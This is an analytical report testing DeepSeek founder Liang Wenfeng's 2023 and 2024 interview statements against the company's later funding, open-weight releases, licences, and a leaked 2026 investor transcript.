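# Liang Wenfeng's 2023 and 2024 interviews and DeepSeek's later conduct

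## The two interviews and the man who gave them

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that builds large language models, the kind of system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his name with a hedge fund, founded it in 2023. He seldom speaks in public, and most of what outsiders know of his intentions comes from two long interviews with the Chinese business outlet Waves, in May 2023 and July 2024. In them he said that DeepSeek would pursue artificial general intelligence through research and would keep its models open. In the second interview he added that it had no short-term plan to raise money.

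Two years later, in October 2026, DeepSeek closed its second private funding round, worth about $15 billion. It had hired a state-owned investment bank and was aiming for a Shanghai listing early in 2027, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Yet it was still giving models away. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running log of model releases, found downloadable files for the V4-Pro model of April 2026 and the V4-Flash update of July. When he wrote about August's update to V4-Pro, customers could only rent it. He thought the files would probably follow but could not confirm it.

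The first fact is a broken promise and the second a kept one only if Liang promised those things, which depends on what he said in Chinese and how firmly he said it.

### The terms

In both interviews, Liang says his goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Definitions vary, and there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable tasks, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report reprinted by Fidelity.

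A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. If the developer publishes them, the model has "open weights", and anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's help. The developer may still keep the training data and training code private, so the models that Liang and most journalists call "open source" are often less open than the phrase suggests.

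The other way to use a model is through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the developer's servers, and a customer's program sends it text and gets an answer back for a fee. Developers count the text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. DeepSeek offers some models both ways. The July V4-Flash update, for example, has 304 billion parameters and is a 167-gigabyte download. DeepSeek also sells API access to it for 14 US cents per million input tokens and 27 cents per million output tokens (Willison, 2026).

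### From High-Flyer to DeepSeek

Liang told Waves in 2024 that he grew up in the 1980s in a minor city in Guangdong, in southern China, where his father taught primary school. The main source for his early career is Yu Lili, the journalist who conducted both interviews. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (2023) writes that he studied AI at Zhejiang University and was already convinced in 2008 that it would change the world, which few people then believed. After graduating he rented a cheap flat in Chengdu and tried to apply AI to one field after another, failing until he tried finance. A friend building flying machines in a poor part of Shenzhen had asked Liang to join, but he did not. The friend's company became DJI, the drone maker.

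The finance business became High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which uses mathematical models to choose its trades. Sources disagree about when it began. Yu dates it to 2015, and CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster's English channel, dates it to 2016. Wikipedia's *Liang Wenfeng* helps explain the disagreement by listing three ventures: an investment firm Liang founded with a fellow alumnus, Xu Jin, in 2013, a technology company the two founded in 2015, and another venture he founded with two engineering classmates in February 2016. Liang counts from about 2008. In August 2021 the fund's assets passed 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), and people in the trade ranked it among the "four heavenly kings" of Chinese quantitative investing, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025).

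High-Flyer also bought an unusual number of GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. Liang told Yu that its stock grew from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. The fund's first supercomputer, Firefly I, cost nearly 200 million yuan and held 1,100 GPUs. Its successor, Firefly II, cost a billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2023 no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, and many in the industry thought that training a large model from scratch required at least 10,000 A100s. High-Flyer bought its chips before the United States restricted their sale to China, and Fortune (2025) treats this timing as critical.

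The public figure for DeepSeek's chip stock is 10,000 Nvidia A100s, but not everyone accepts that as the total. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel guessed in 2024 that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of a newer Nvidia generation, according to *Deepseek* in ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on China and technology.

Liang said that a few cards would have been enough for trading and that curiosity about what AI could do had driven most of the buying. He compared it to a family that buys a piano because it can afford one and because people in the house are eager to play. Outsiders cannot check this motive, but the dates fit it reasonably well. High-Flyer put money into Firefly II in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made large models a popular investment.

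On 11 April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would build large models, and in May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at a price so low that the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI cut its own within five days. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. The Chinese press called DeepSeek the Pinduoduo of AI, after the discount shopping company. This price war led to the second interview.

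### What Waves published

Waves (暗涌, *Anyong*, "undercurrent"), a sub-brand of the technology outlet 36Kr, published the 2023 interview on WeChat late on 23 May. Yu Lili wrote it and Liu Jing edited it, and Yu presented it as Liang's first public interview in more than ten years in business. The headline was about High-Flyer, which made sense because DeepSeek was then a name and an initial team, partly on loan from the fund. Nearly everything Liang said about DeepSeek was therefore a statement of intent.

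The conversation starts with why a hedge fund would want to build large models, moves on to the GPU stockpile, then to hiring and management, and ends with whether curiosity can sustain people for long. Yu pressed Liang hardest on money. She asked who would pay for research when copying was so much cheaper, and how he could keep going when two or three hundred million dollars was barely enough to enter the field. She said that GPUs lose a fifth of their value each year, and that some people thought a quant fund that talked about AI was hyping its other businesses. Liang conceded that a commercial reason for basic research probably could not be found.

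The second interview, again by Yu and Liu, appeared on 17 July 2024. *Unveiling DeepSeek* (Yu, 2024), one of several English versions, keeps the date and both names. Yu seems to have visited the office, since she describes a row of meeting rooms with doors on both sides, which staff told her were meant to allow chance encounters. She reports that Liang spent his days like his researchers, reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions.

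By now he had a successful model, so her questions turned to choices that looked odd for a company. She asked whether the price cut was a grab for users, why DeepSeek built no applications, and what would protect it if it published its methods and rivals copied them. OpenAI and the French lab Mistral had both moved from open to closed models, and she asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. She also asked about press reports that High-Flyer meant to spin the lab off and list it on the stock market. The later parts of the interview deal with recruitment, the route to AGI and whether a weakening economy would stifle original research.

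The questions are more probing than Yu's introduction, which calls Liang a technological idealist who puts right and wrong ahead of profit and loss. Its praise of his ability comes from unnamed industry insiders and DeepSeek's own researchers. The interviews are a reliable record of what Liang was willing to see published under his name, but much weaker evidence of how the company ran.

### Chinese originals and English versions

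Most people outside China know the interviews in translation. A translator using the name Cosmia Nebula put both into English, and an archived copy on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website also includes the Chinese text of the 2023 interview. ChinaTalk published an annotated translation of the 2024 interview late that year, and the Chinese original survives in reposts. The versions agree on the order of the questions and the substance of nearly every answer, but in some places they differ on a word that determines how much Liang committed himself to.

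In 2023 Yu asked what would set DeepSeek apart from the big technology companies. Liang replied that their models might be tied to their own platforms, "while ours are open", in Cosmia Nebula's translation. The Chinese is 我们是完全自由的, "we are completely free", which in context means that DeepSeek has no platform to promote. The translator's choice is understandable, because Liang had talked about sharing results in the previous answer. But English readers will think he is talking about publishing models, which he isn't in the Chinese.

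A sentence from 2024 became firmer in translation in a different way. Asked about applications, Liang said that in the long run DeepSeek hoped to form an ecosystem (我们希望形成一种生态) in which the industry would use its technology and DeepSeek would be responsible only for base models and frontier research. In the Chinese wording, "hoped" applies to both the ecosystem and DeepSeek's role in it. ChinaTalk split the sentence in two and applied the hope only to the ecosystem. Its second sentence begins "Our focus will remain on foundational models", which reads as a policy.

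Translators can be too cautious, too. In the same interview, Liang said that OpenAI was not a god and could not always be in front (不可能一直). ChinaTalk's milder translation is that OpenAI "won't necessarily always be at the forefront".

Other errors matter mostly to anyone quoting figures. Yu put the cost of entering the field at 50 million US dollars, but Cosmia Nebula's text gives 50 million yuan, about a seventh as much. The description of DJI changed from a hundred-billion-dollar company to a hundred-million-dollar one. When Liang said that computing power and a team of engineers gave DeepSeek "half the chips", he used the word 筹码, gambling chips, picking up Yu's image of a seat at the card table. An English reader who has just read about 10,000 GPUs could easily think he meant processors. MR Online credits the questions to an interviewer called An Yong, but that is the name of the outlet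 that ran the interview, not a person.

### Why these two texts are the baseline

CGTN and Reuters, both writing in January 2025, knew of no media interviews Liang had given besides the two with Waves, and DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked for one. His reticence seems to be a personal habit and not just company policy. Jiang, Cao and colleagues report in *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China’s narrative* that in 2022 he gave 138 million yuan to Chinese charities under the pseudonym "an ordinary little pig".

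When Liang gave the interviews matters as much as how few he gave. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a free assistant, and technology shares fell around the world. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* puts the loss at $1 trillion. The same month Liang was invited to give his views on government policy at a state symposium, alongside senior officials and academics. From then on, anything he said could move markets or embarrass a ministry. In 2023 and 2024 his readers were mainly people in Chinese technology and finance, and he could talk about his plans with far less risk.

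Even then, Liang had a reason to emphasize his ideals, because DeepSeek was hiring in both years. He told Yu in 2023 that the lab still needed more people. In 2024 she asked him how a company that avoided publicity could be the first choice of the best researchers, and he answered that it worked on the hardest problems. Talk of curiosity, open publication and indifference to quick money would attract the young researchers he wanted. He may have meant every word, and the lab's later conduct is some evidence of whether he did.

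The one later record of Liang talking at length is a transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors in 2026. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, published it with a warning that neither he nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

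## Which statements can be tested, and against what evidence

Liang's answers to Yu fall into four kinds, and the same later event counts differently against each.

- A commitment binds the speaker to do something or to refrain from it. "We will not change to closed source", in ChinaTalk's translation of the 2024 interview, is the plainest one Liang made. If DeepSeek does otherwise, he has broken his word.
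- A plan is what the speaker intends at the time. In 2023 Liang expected DeepSeek to begin with language models and go on to models with vision. Someone who drops a plan has changed his mind, which he is entitled to do.
- A description of present practice is true or false on the day. Liang told Yu in 2023 that High-Flyer gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity. If the giving stopped later, the practice changed, but he had still told her the truth.
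- A forecast concerns things the speaker does not control. If it fails, he made an error.

To decide how much weight to give one of Liang's answers, it helps to ask whether it names a specific act, sets a time limit or includes an escape clause, and whether an outsider could tell if DeepSeek went against it.

Liang's remark about charity is hard to test. He named an act and a frequency, "every year", but no deadline. He also said High-Flyer could change its giving if DeepSeek's research needed the money, so a change would not necessarily break the commitment. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a breach, since he made his own 2022 donation under a pseudonym.

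A forecast from the same interview is much easier to test. Liang thought that both big companies and start-ups would have built their own large language models by the next year at the latest. This names an observable event and a deadline, and leaves no room for reinterpretation. He was right, as both kinds of company were selling their own models by the price war of May 2024. The forecast was not bold, since Baidu had launched its own chatbot two months before he spoke.

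### Two forecasts without a deadline

In 2024 Yu asked how long AGI would take. "It could be two, five, or ten years", Liang answered, and in any case it would come within our lifetimes. He would not be proved wrong if AGI failed to arrive by July of 2026, 2029 or 2034. He said only that it "could be" two or five years, and the clause about lifetimes allows for more than ten, since he is only in his early forties.

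The first date has now passed. Two months before it, Liang told investors that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones within the year, but that this still wasn't AGI, according to Phoenix Technology's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the 2026 transcript. So by his own standard, AGI had not arrived after about two years. This doesn't refute the forecast, which allowed for ten.

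It may not be possible to check the later dates either. The Low Down, a newsletter by the firm Momentum Works, printed part of the same transcript in English. In it, an investor asks whether AGI will arrive gradually, with no critical point. Liang agrees that there is none, and adds that progress may become non-linear once AI speeds up AI research. If there is no critical point, nobody will be able to say what day AGI arrived. The 2024 answer can't be tested unless AI stalls for decades.

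Yu also asked what would happen to the six other Chinese start-ups building large models. Liang said that "two or three may survive" and that those with a clear position and tighter operations had the best chance. Yu did not name the six, and the translator, Cosmia Nebula, wrote in a note that they did not know which companies she meant. The Chinese press usually counts Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI as the six.

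All six were still operating at least a year after the interview, but their situations differed widely. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and StepFun raised about 5 billion yuan that month. In July 2026 Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* counted Moonshot and Z.ai among the well-funded start-ups putting pressure on DeepSeek. Baichuan, however, had narrowed its work to medicine. 01.AI had stopped training very large models in 2025 and begun selling services built on other companies' models, including DeepSeek's.

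Whether Liang was right depends on what "survive" means. If it means staying in business, he was too pessimistic. If it means still training general-purpose models that compete with the best, four companies qualified in early 2026, one more than he allowed for. He also hedged, saying that the other companies might transform and that things of value would take a different form, a description that fits 01.AI fairly well. Because he gave no date and four could still become three, the forecast can't be shown to be wrong.

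Liang has since made a similar prediction. In The Low Down's version of the investor meeting, he says that China has far too many companies building foundation models and that three or four will end up in real competition. He again gives no date, and he now counts the whole field, including the technology giants.

### Four verdicts

This report compares what Liang said with what DeepSeek did and labels each statement. "Kept" means that DeepSeek's conduct matched the statement through early December 2026, though for an open-ended statement that verdict is always provisional. "Departed from" means that the conduct did not match. Whether that was a broken promise or something milder depends on the kind of statement. For forecasts, the labels are "right" and "wrong". "Untestable" covers remarks that no event could contradict, such as the AGI date.

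"Never promised" is for cases where DeepSeek did change course but the promise appears only in other people's retellings. In July 2026 the Chinese outlet Guiji Guancha wrote that DeepSeek's first outside funding round broke Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization" (translated by the China newsletter Sinocism, 2026). Liang states no such principle in either interview.

Researchers have scored AI companies' promises before, with better material than Liang's interviews. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments that American companies began signing in 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

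The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and a company has some reason not to disclose how it guards its weights, so a zero on that rubric doesn't prove bad security. Under the scheme above, some of those zeros would be "untestable", which is less damning and probably fairer.

DeepSeek was not one of the 16 White House signatories, and Liang's interviews are much harder to score than their commitments. The signatories all accepted the same text, knowing that others would hold them to it. Liang answered whatever Yu asked, and she did not press him to define "short term" or "closed source", terms a pledge would have had to define. No other company answered the same questions, so a percentage for DeepSeek could not be compared with another company's.

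### What counts as evidence of conduct

The best evidence is the model files DeepSeek has published and their licences, because anyone can download the files, read the licence and note the date. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, with both the code and the model under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. DeepSeek cannot take back the copies that people already have. Repositories are weaker evidence when something is missing. The missing files for August's V4-Pro update, for instance, could mean either that DeepSeek was late or that it had decided not to release them.

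Company registry filings are another source of evidence. Digital Today, a Korean outlet relaying a South China Morning Post report of April 2026, gives figures from Qichacha, a Chinese database of company records. Liang's recorded stake in DeepSeek rose from 1% to 34%, and his paid-in capital from 100,000 yuan to 5.1 million. The company's registered capital rose from 10 million yuan to 15 million. These figures are consistent, since 5.1 is 34% of 15, and they imply that the entire increase in registered capital was Liang's. They do not show why he wanted a larger stake. Filings can also list funds without naming the people behind them. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026) counts roughly 100 institutions and individuals behind the fund entities of the ten institutions in the first outside round.

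DeepSeek's own pages are good evidence for prices and release dates, because a false entry would lose it customers. They are weaker evidence for claims that flatter the company. The pages also change, so a dated copy of a price list is better evidence than the live page.

Press reports of private talks deserve less trust, even when the reporters are good. On 22 May 2026, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) described a first round of 70 billion yuan at a $45 billion valuation, led by Alibaba, Tencent and a state chip fund. The round that closed raised a little over 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about $54 billion, according to the article that Sinocism translated. Tencent took part, but the article's list of investors doesn't include Alibaba or the chip fund. TMTPost may have described the talks accurately as they stood in May, but the terms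 and investors can change before a round closes.

The 2026 transcript is the weakest evidence of what DeepSeek did. But no source after 2024 is better on Liang's own reasons, so the transcript's flaws need a closer look.

### The leaked transcript

The meeting took place online on 20 May 2026. DeepSeek had mostly chosen its investors by then, and most of them had never met Liang, according to Liu. Liu writes for the Chinese outlet elsewhere and is probably the Liu Jing who edited both Waves interviews. Li and Wen (2026) put the meeting's length at 3 hours 44 minutes in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a National Business Daily report. Liang talked for the first two and a half hours, then took questions for about an hour.

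The text came out two months later, on 22 July, when the outlet elsewhere published an edited record, according to JRJ's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). A fuller file circulated in the industry that night. Some of the first posts soon disappeared, but people had already copied and translated them, according to *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026), from the Polish site Spider's Web. Within days DeepSeek told potential investors that its second funding round was on hold.

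Yao (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, describes the file as a 42-page PDF dated 16 July. According to its note, software transcribed the audio and AI then tidied the text. Also according to the note, the text does not distinguish speakers, names and numbers may be wrong, and readers should defer to the original recording. Yao searched for that recording inside and outside China but could not find it.

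The warning about names is justified. In one passage Liang talks about cutting the price of "DDCP", apparently one of DeepSeek's own models. Li and Wen's version mentions "V3.2 Flash", which looks like two DeepSeek models, V3.2 and V4-Flash, run together. In The Low Down an investor asks about a coding agent catching up with the "MILES/office" level, and Liang replies that the "office" target is fairly certain but the "MIS" one is not. Momentum Works takes MILES and MIS to be a training framework, but that makes little sense in a question about catching up. The words sound more like Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's Claude models. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, also found that speech recognition had garbled the names of competitors' models.

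Summaries can also make figures ambiguous. Phoenix Technology's summary gives DeepSeek's computing power as 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, with no number after the H. Nvidia has sold both an H100 and an H20, and the H100 is several times as powerful for training.

The versions in circulation are also cut differently. Tencent Technology, a news channel of one of DeepSeek's new investors, published 118 entries. Li and Wen reduced some 34,000 characters to ten themes and six exchanges. The Low Down chose 13 questions and printed every answer under Liang's name, although the PDF does not mark who is speaking. One answer moves from research priorities to hallucination and then to the cost of labelling data, which the investor had not asked about, so an editor or a machine probably dropped some questions. Guiji Guancha promised "only light editing" of its text. Sinocism had Claude translate that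 text and then edited the result, so the English version is at least two steps removed from what Liang said.

These differences can affect how firmly Liang seems to speak. Phoenix Technology quotes him as telling investors that the strongest models 也会开源, which most readers would take as "will also be open source". Reuters, working from an account in the state-owned outlet Yicai, says DeepSeek is "likely" to keep its most advanced models open. The word 会 can mean either, and his tone in the recording might help show which he meant.

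The best reason to think the document is genuine is Liu's article, which appeared on 18 June, five weeks before the leak. It describes a four-hour meeting and quotes Liang on restraint, on keeping the team stable and on ordinary people doing extraordinary things. The PDF contains all of these, the last in almost the same words. An unnamed institutional investor in DeepSeek also told Li and Wen that the record was authentic. Beliūnas adds that the pricing rule in the transcript, roughly a sixfold return on computing cost, fits the 545% theoretical margin that DeepSeek published in early 2025.

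That last check is weaker than it looks, since a forger could have read the same figure. Yao argues that the better a text fits the familiar image of Liang, the less likely readers are to doubt it. Still, inventing nearly four hours of technical conversation would be a lot of work, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people close to the talks who said Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. The transcript is very probably a record of the real meeting, but any single name, number or hedge in it may be wrong.

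DeepSeek did not answer National Business Daily or Bloomberg in July, and Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, found no official confirmation. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still reported none on 22 October. None of these outlets reports a denial either. DeepSeek seldom answers journalists, so its silence is little evidence either way.

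## Keeping the models open

Liang talked about openness in both interviews but made a promise only in the second. In 2023 he told Yu that DeepSeek was thinking of sharing "most of our training results" with the public and combining this with commercialisation. This was a loose plan with no date. "Most" left DeepSeek room to keep back its best model, and "training results" could mean the weights or what the researchers had learned from producing them. DeepSeek could have released some papers and an old model, sold access to everything else, and still have done roughly what he described.

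A year later Yu asked whether DeepSeek would follow OpenAI and Mistral in closing its models. Liang answered, in ChinaTalk's translation, "We will not change to closed source", and added that having a strong technical ecosystem first was more important.

This is the strongest commitment in either interview. It rules out a specific act, closing the models. It has no time limit, whereas in his next answer, about fundraising, Liang spoke only of "the short term". It also has no conditions, such as DeepSeek being able to afford it. Anyone can check it by seeing whether a model's weights are available to download.

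It is less clear what would count as closing the models. A lab can publish small models for years while selling access to its best one. When Yu asked her question, Mistral published the weights of several models but not those of its largest, Mistral Large. Yu counted this as a move to closed source, and Liang did not object. By that standard, DeepSeek would break the promise if it withheld the weights of its flagship, even if it kept publishing smaller models.

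English readers have often seen a stronger promise than the one Liang made. ChinaTalk wrote in its introduction to the 2024 interview that DeepSeek had committed to open-sourcing "all of its models", but Liang never said "all". When ChinaTalk published this in late 2024, DeepSeek's website was already running R1-Lite-Preview, which the same introduction mentions and whose weights nobody could download. This broke the promise as ChinaTalk described it, but not as Liang made it.

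### Liang's case for openness

Yu doubted that openness made business sense for a company like DeepSeek, since rivals could quickly copy any invention it published. Her example was multi-head latent attention (MLA), one of the techniques behind V2's low price. MLA cuts the memory that a model uses to keep track of a text to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount.

Liang argued that when a technology is changing fast, secrecy protects a company only for a while. Even OpenAI, he said, could not stop others from catching up. He concluded that the value of a company like DeepSeek must lie in a team that has learned how to invent, which rivals can't download. In his view, the team loses nothing by publishing. Researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and the company earns respect, which attracts people. He called open source more of a cultural behaviour than a commercial one.

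Liang's ecosystem argument concerned China as much as DeepSeek. He said Nvidia's lead was the work of the whole Western technical community rather than one company. He thought Chinese chips struggled because they had no such community and their makers had only second-hand information, so China needed people working at the technical frontier.

Liang's claim that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing is the weak point. Later in the interview, Yu reminded him of his view that technology has no absolute secrets. Liang agreed, but said that copying takes time and money, which was why Nvidia's moat was still quite wide. If copying takes time, a company that publishes its weights and a detailed paper gives up some of the lead it would have had by keeping quiet. Both of Liang's answers can be right only if DeepSeek invents new things faster than its rivals absorb the old ones.

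Rivals did absorb them. Moonshot, one of the six start-ups that Yu asked about, built its Kimi K2 model of July 2025 on a design close to DeepSeek-V3's, including MLA. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models, that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its own Nemotron family. They also note that on 20 October 2026 the top open model in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis came from Xiaomi, the phone maker. DeepSeek still dominated their comparison of price and performance on a software engineering benchmark. Its team evidently has some kind of moat, but not one wide enough to keep DeepSeek in first place even among open models.

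The claim that closed moats are temporary has held up better for individual inventions than as a forecast of which companies would be ahead. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1, of comparable ability, four months later. But the closed labs have kept finding new advantages as the old ones disappeared. In May 2026 Liang expected America to keep its lead in capability for now, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an essay on the leaked transcript.

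The ecosystem argument has the best support. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that after ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese labs built their first models on Meta's open Llama models. Liang told Yu in 2024 that Llama's design was about two generations behind the frontier in efficiency, and that a lab aiming for AGI had to study new designs. Two years later, the American company Nvidia was training models with the help of Chinese ones.

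### The release record

DeepSeek was less open when Liang made his promise than it is now. It published the weights of V2 under its own licence, which was free and allowed commercial use but imposed conditions. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' legal terms, lists several of them in a machine-written summary. Users could not use the model to automate decisions affecting somebody's legal rights, to discriminate on personal characteristics or to harm minors. Anyone who passed the model on, or built another from it, had to impose the same restrictions. DeepSeek also reserved the right to remotely cut off users who broke the terms, though it is hard to see how it could do this to a copy on someone else's computer.

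V3 came out under the same sort of licence in December 2024. The AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3* entry calls it "open-source", as most people did. A month later DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence and dropped the conditions on use. The MIT licence requires only that users preserve the copyright and licence notice, according to ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* (2026). Every model since R1 has carried the same licence, according to ChinaTalk's essay. Liang had promised only that DeepSeek would not become less open, so dropping the conditions went beyond his promise.

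The table lists the main releases. Most API dates come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). A gap of "none" means the weights appeared within about a day of the API launch.

| Model | API launch | Weights public? | Gap | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | Yes | None | DeepSeek's own |
| V2-0628 | 28 June 2024 | Yes | About three weeks | DeepSeek's own |
| V2.5 | 5 September 2024 | Yes | None | DeepSeek's own |
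| R1-Lite-Preview | No API; web chat from November 2024 | No | – | – |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | Yes | None | DeepSeek's own |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Yes | None | MIT |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Yes | None | MIT |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Yes | None | MIT |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Yes | None | MIT |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Yes | None | MIT |
| V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | 1 December 2025 | Yes | None | MIT |
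| V4-Pro and V4-Flash (previews) | 24 April 2026 | Yes | None | MIT |
| V4-Flash-0731 | 31 July 2026 | Yes | 12 days at most | MIT |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 13 August 2026 | Yes | Short, exact length unclear | MIT |
| V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 21 August 2026 | Reportedly | About ten days | Unconfirmed |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | Yes | None | MIT |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Yes | Three days at most | MIT |

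The August update to V4-Pro at first looked like a possible exception, because customers could use it only through the API. Willison (2026) later added a note to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that the weights, an 893-gigabyte download, were on Hugging Face, the American site where DeepSeek publishes its models. DeepSeek had only delayed their release.

DeepSeek tends to publish the weights at once when it starts a new generation of models. Its Chinese news page describes the V4 preview as going live and becoming open source at the same time. For V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture, DeepSeek (2026) linked the weights and technical report in the launch announcement, and Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, confirmed the MIT licence that day. Gaps between launch and the release of weights mostly occur with updates within a generation,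 when DeepSeek retrains a model it has already published. The July V4-Flash update, for example, has the same architecture and size as the April preview, and DeepSeek put its code and weights under the MIT licence. A ten-day gap might give DeepSeek a little exclusive revenue, or it might just be the time needed to prepare the files. Outsiders can't tell which, but DeepSeek has not closed a model in either case.

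R1-Lite-Preview is the only general-purpose model in the table that the public could use but never download. DeepSeek offered it as a preview and replaced it two months later with R1, which was better and fully downloadable. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek broke its commitment to keep its models open.

On 13 November 2026 DeepSeek began to sell several of its app's components as separate services, including speech recognition and speech synthesis. In the change log entry, DeepSeek mentions open-sourcing a demonstration chat program but no weights for the speech models. If the speech models stay private, DeepSeek will have begun to sell some models that it does not share. They aren't its flagship, though, and by the standard that Yu applied to Mistral, keeping them private would hardly count as a change to closed source. The search service, which DeepSeek opened to developers on 17 October,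 is a different sort of product, since most of its value is in an index of hundreds of billions of web pages.

Published weights have also protected customers from DeepSeek's own decisions. When it launched V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and the experimental vision model from its API, the latter after less than three weeks. DeepSeek (2026) also announced that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to the new model. Users objected, and according to the change log, DeepSeek kept V4-Pro running "in response to user demand". Besides complaining, V4-Pro's users could have moved to another company that ran the same weights, which would have been impossible with a closed model.

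### Code shared, data withheld

DeepSeek has released a good deal of the software needed to run its models, as well as their weights. AI News (2025) reported that in February 2025 the company announced it would publish five code repositories, starting the following week. They included software for running MLA efficiently on Nvidia's chips and a file system for feeding data to many machines at once. In a post quoted by ITPro, the company called them "humble building blocks in our online service". Experts told ITPro that the release put DeepSeek ahead of its competitors on transparency, though ITPro also reported limits to what the company had revealed. Liang's argument in 2024 had been about papers and models, and he had not promised code of this kind.

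DeepSeek went further in October 2026 by releasing DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models to customers. Brand and Lambert think it is probably far more efficient for DeepSeek's models than the free alternatives, and say no leading lab had shared such a tool before. On 1 December DeepSeek added a version for Huawei's Ascend chips, saying it hoped to help more teams deploy models on Chinese hardware, according to IT Home's *国产算力换挡提速*. The company was already using this version to serve V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, half of the requests received their first token of output within 277 milliseconds, and text then arrived at 138 tokens per second.

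This release is the closest DeepSeek has come to putting Liang's ecosystem argument into practice. In 2024 he said that Chinese chipmakers had only second-hand information. Now any team can read the production code of a lab that runs a large service on a Chinese chip. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as the MIT one. To run a complete service, a team must still supply its own cache system, staged deployment and load balancing, according to United Daily News' *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. The hardware is also a barrier. In its V4.1-Flash announcement, DeepSeek invited anyone planning a large deployment, meaning 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster, to get in touch.

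DeepSeek has never published its training data or the full code for training one of its models from scratch, though it does describe the data in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statements that the base version of V3 was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that the company also obtains private datasets from other companies under signed agreements. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. These descriptions give outsiders some idea of what went into a model, but not enough information to rebuild it.

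Other companies share more of this material. Brand and Lambert report that Nvidia publishes the vast majority of the data behind Nemotron, and that Xiaomi released some of the practice environments it used to train its latest model, a step they call rare at that scale. DeepSeek has never met a strict definition of open source, which requires releasing the materials used to build a model as well as the finished model.

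Liang's 2024 statement does not cover the training data. He promised not to *change* to closed source, and at that time DeepSeek published its weights and papers but kept its data and most of its training code private. It has continued to do both. The 2023 phrase "training results" does not cover the data either, since it refers to what training produces.

### What openness costs

In 2024 Liang said that publishing cost DeepSeek nothing. At that time it had a small API business and a hedge fund to pay its bills, and he told Yu that providing cloud services wasn't its main goal. The claim is harder to believe now, because in May 2026 he told investors that business customers were DeepSeek's largest source of revenue. ChinaTalk infers from the licence that these customers must be buying access to the API, since a company that runs DeepSeek's models on its own machines owes it nothing. Many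 Chinese businesses and government bodies connected R1 to their internal systems in 2025, and DeepSeek earned nothing from those that ran it themselves.

The MIT licence lets other hosts sell DeepSeek's models without sharing the proceeds. Inc. Russia traces this freedom to the release of R1. The American company DigitalOcean sells access to V4-Pro-0813 and advertises that the licence does not restrict commercial use. In Russia, MWS Cloud charges 112 roubles per million input tokens and 451 roubles per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash-1017, including tax, according to CNews' *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026).

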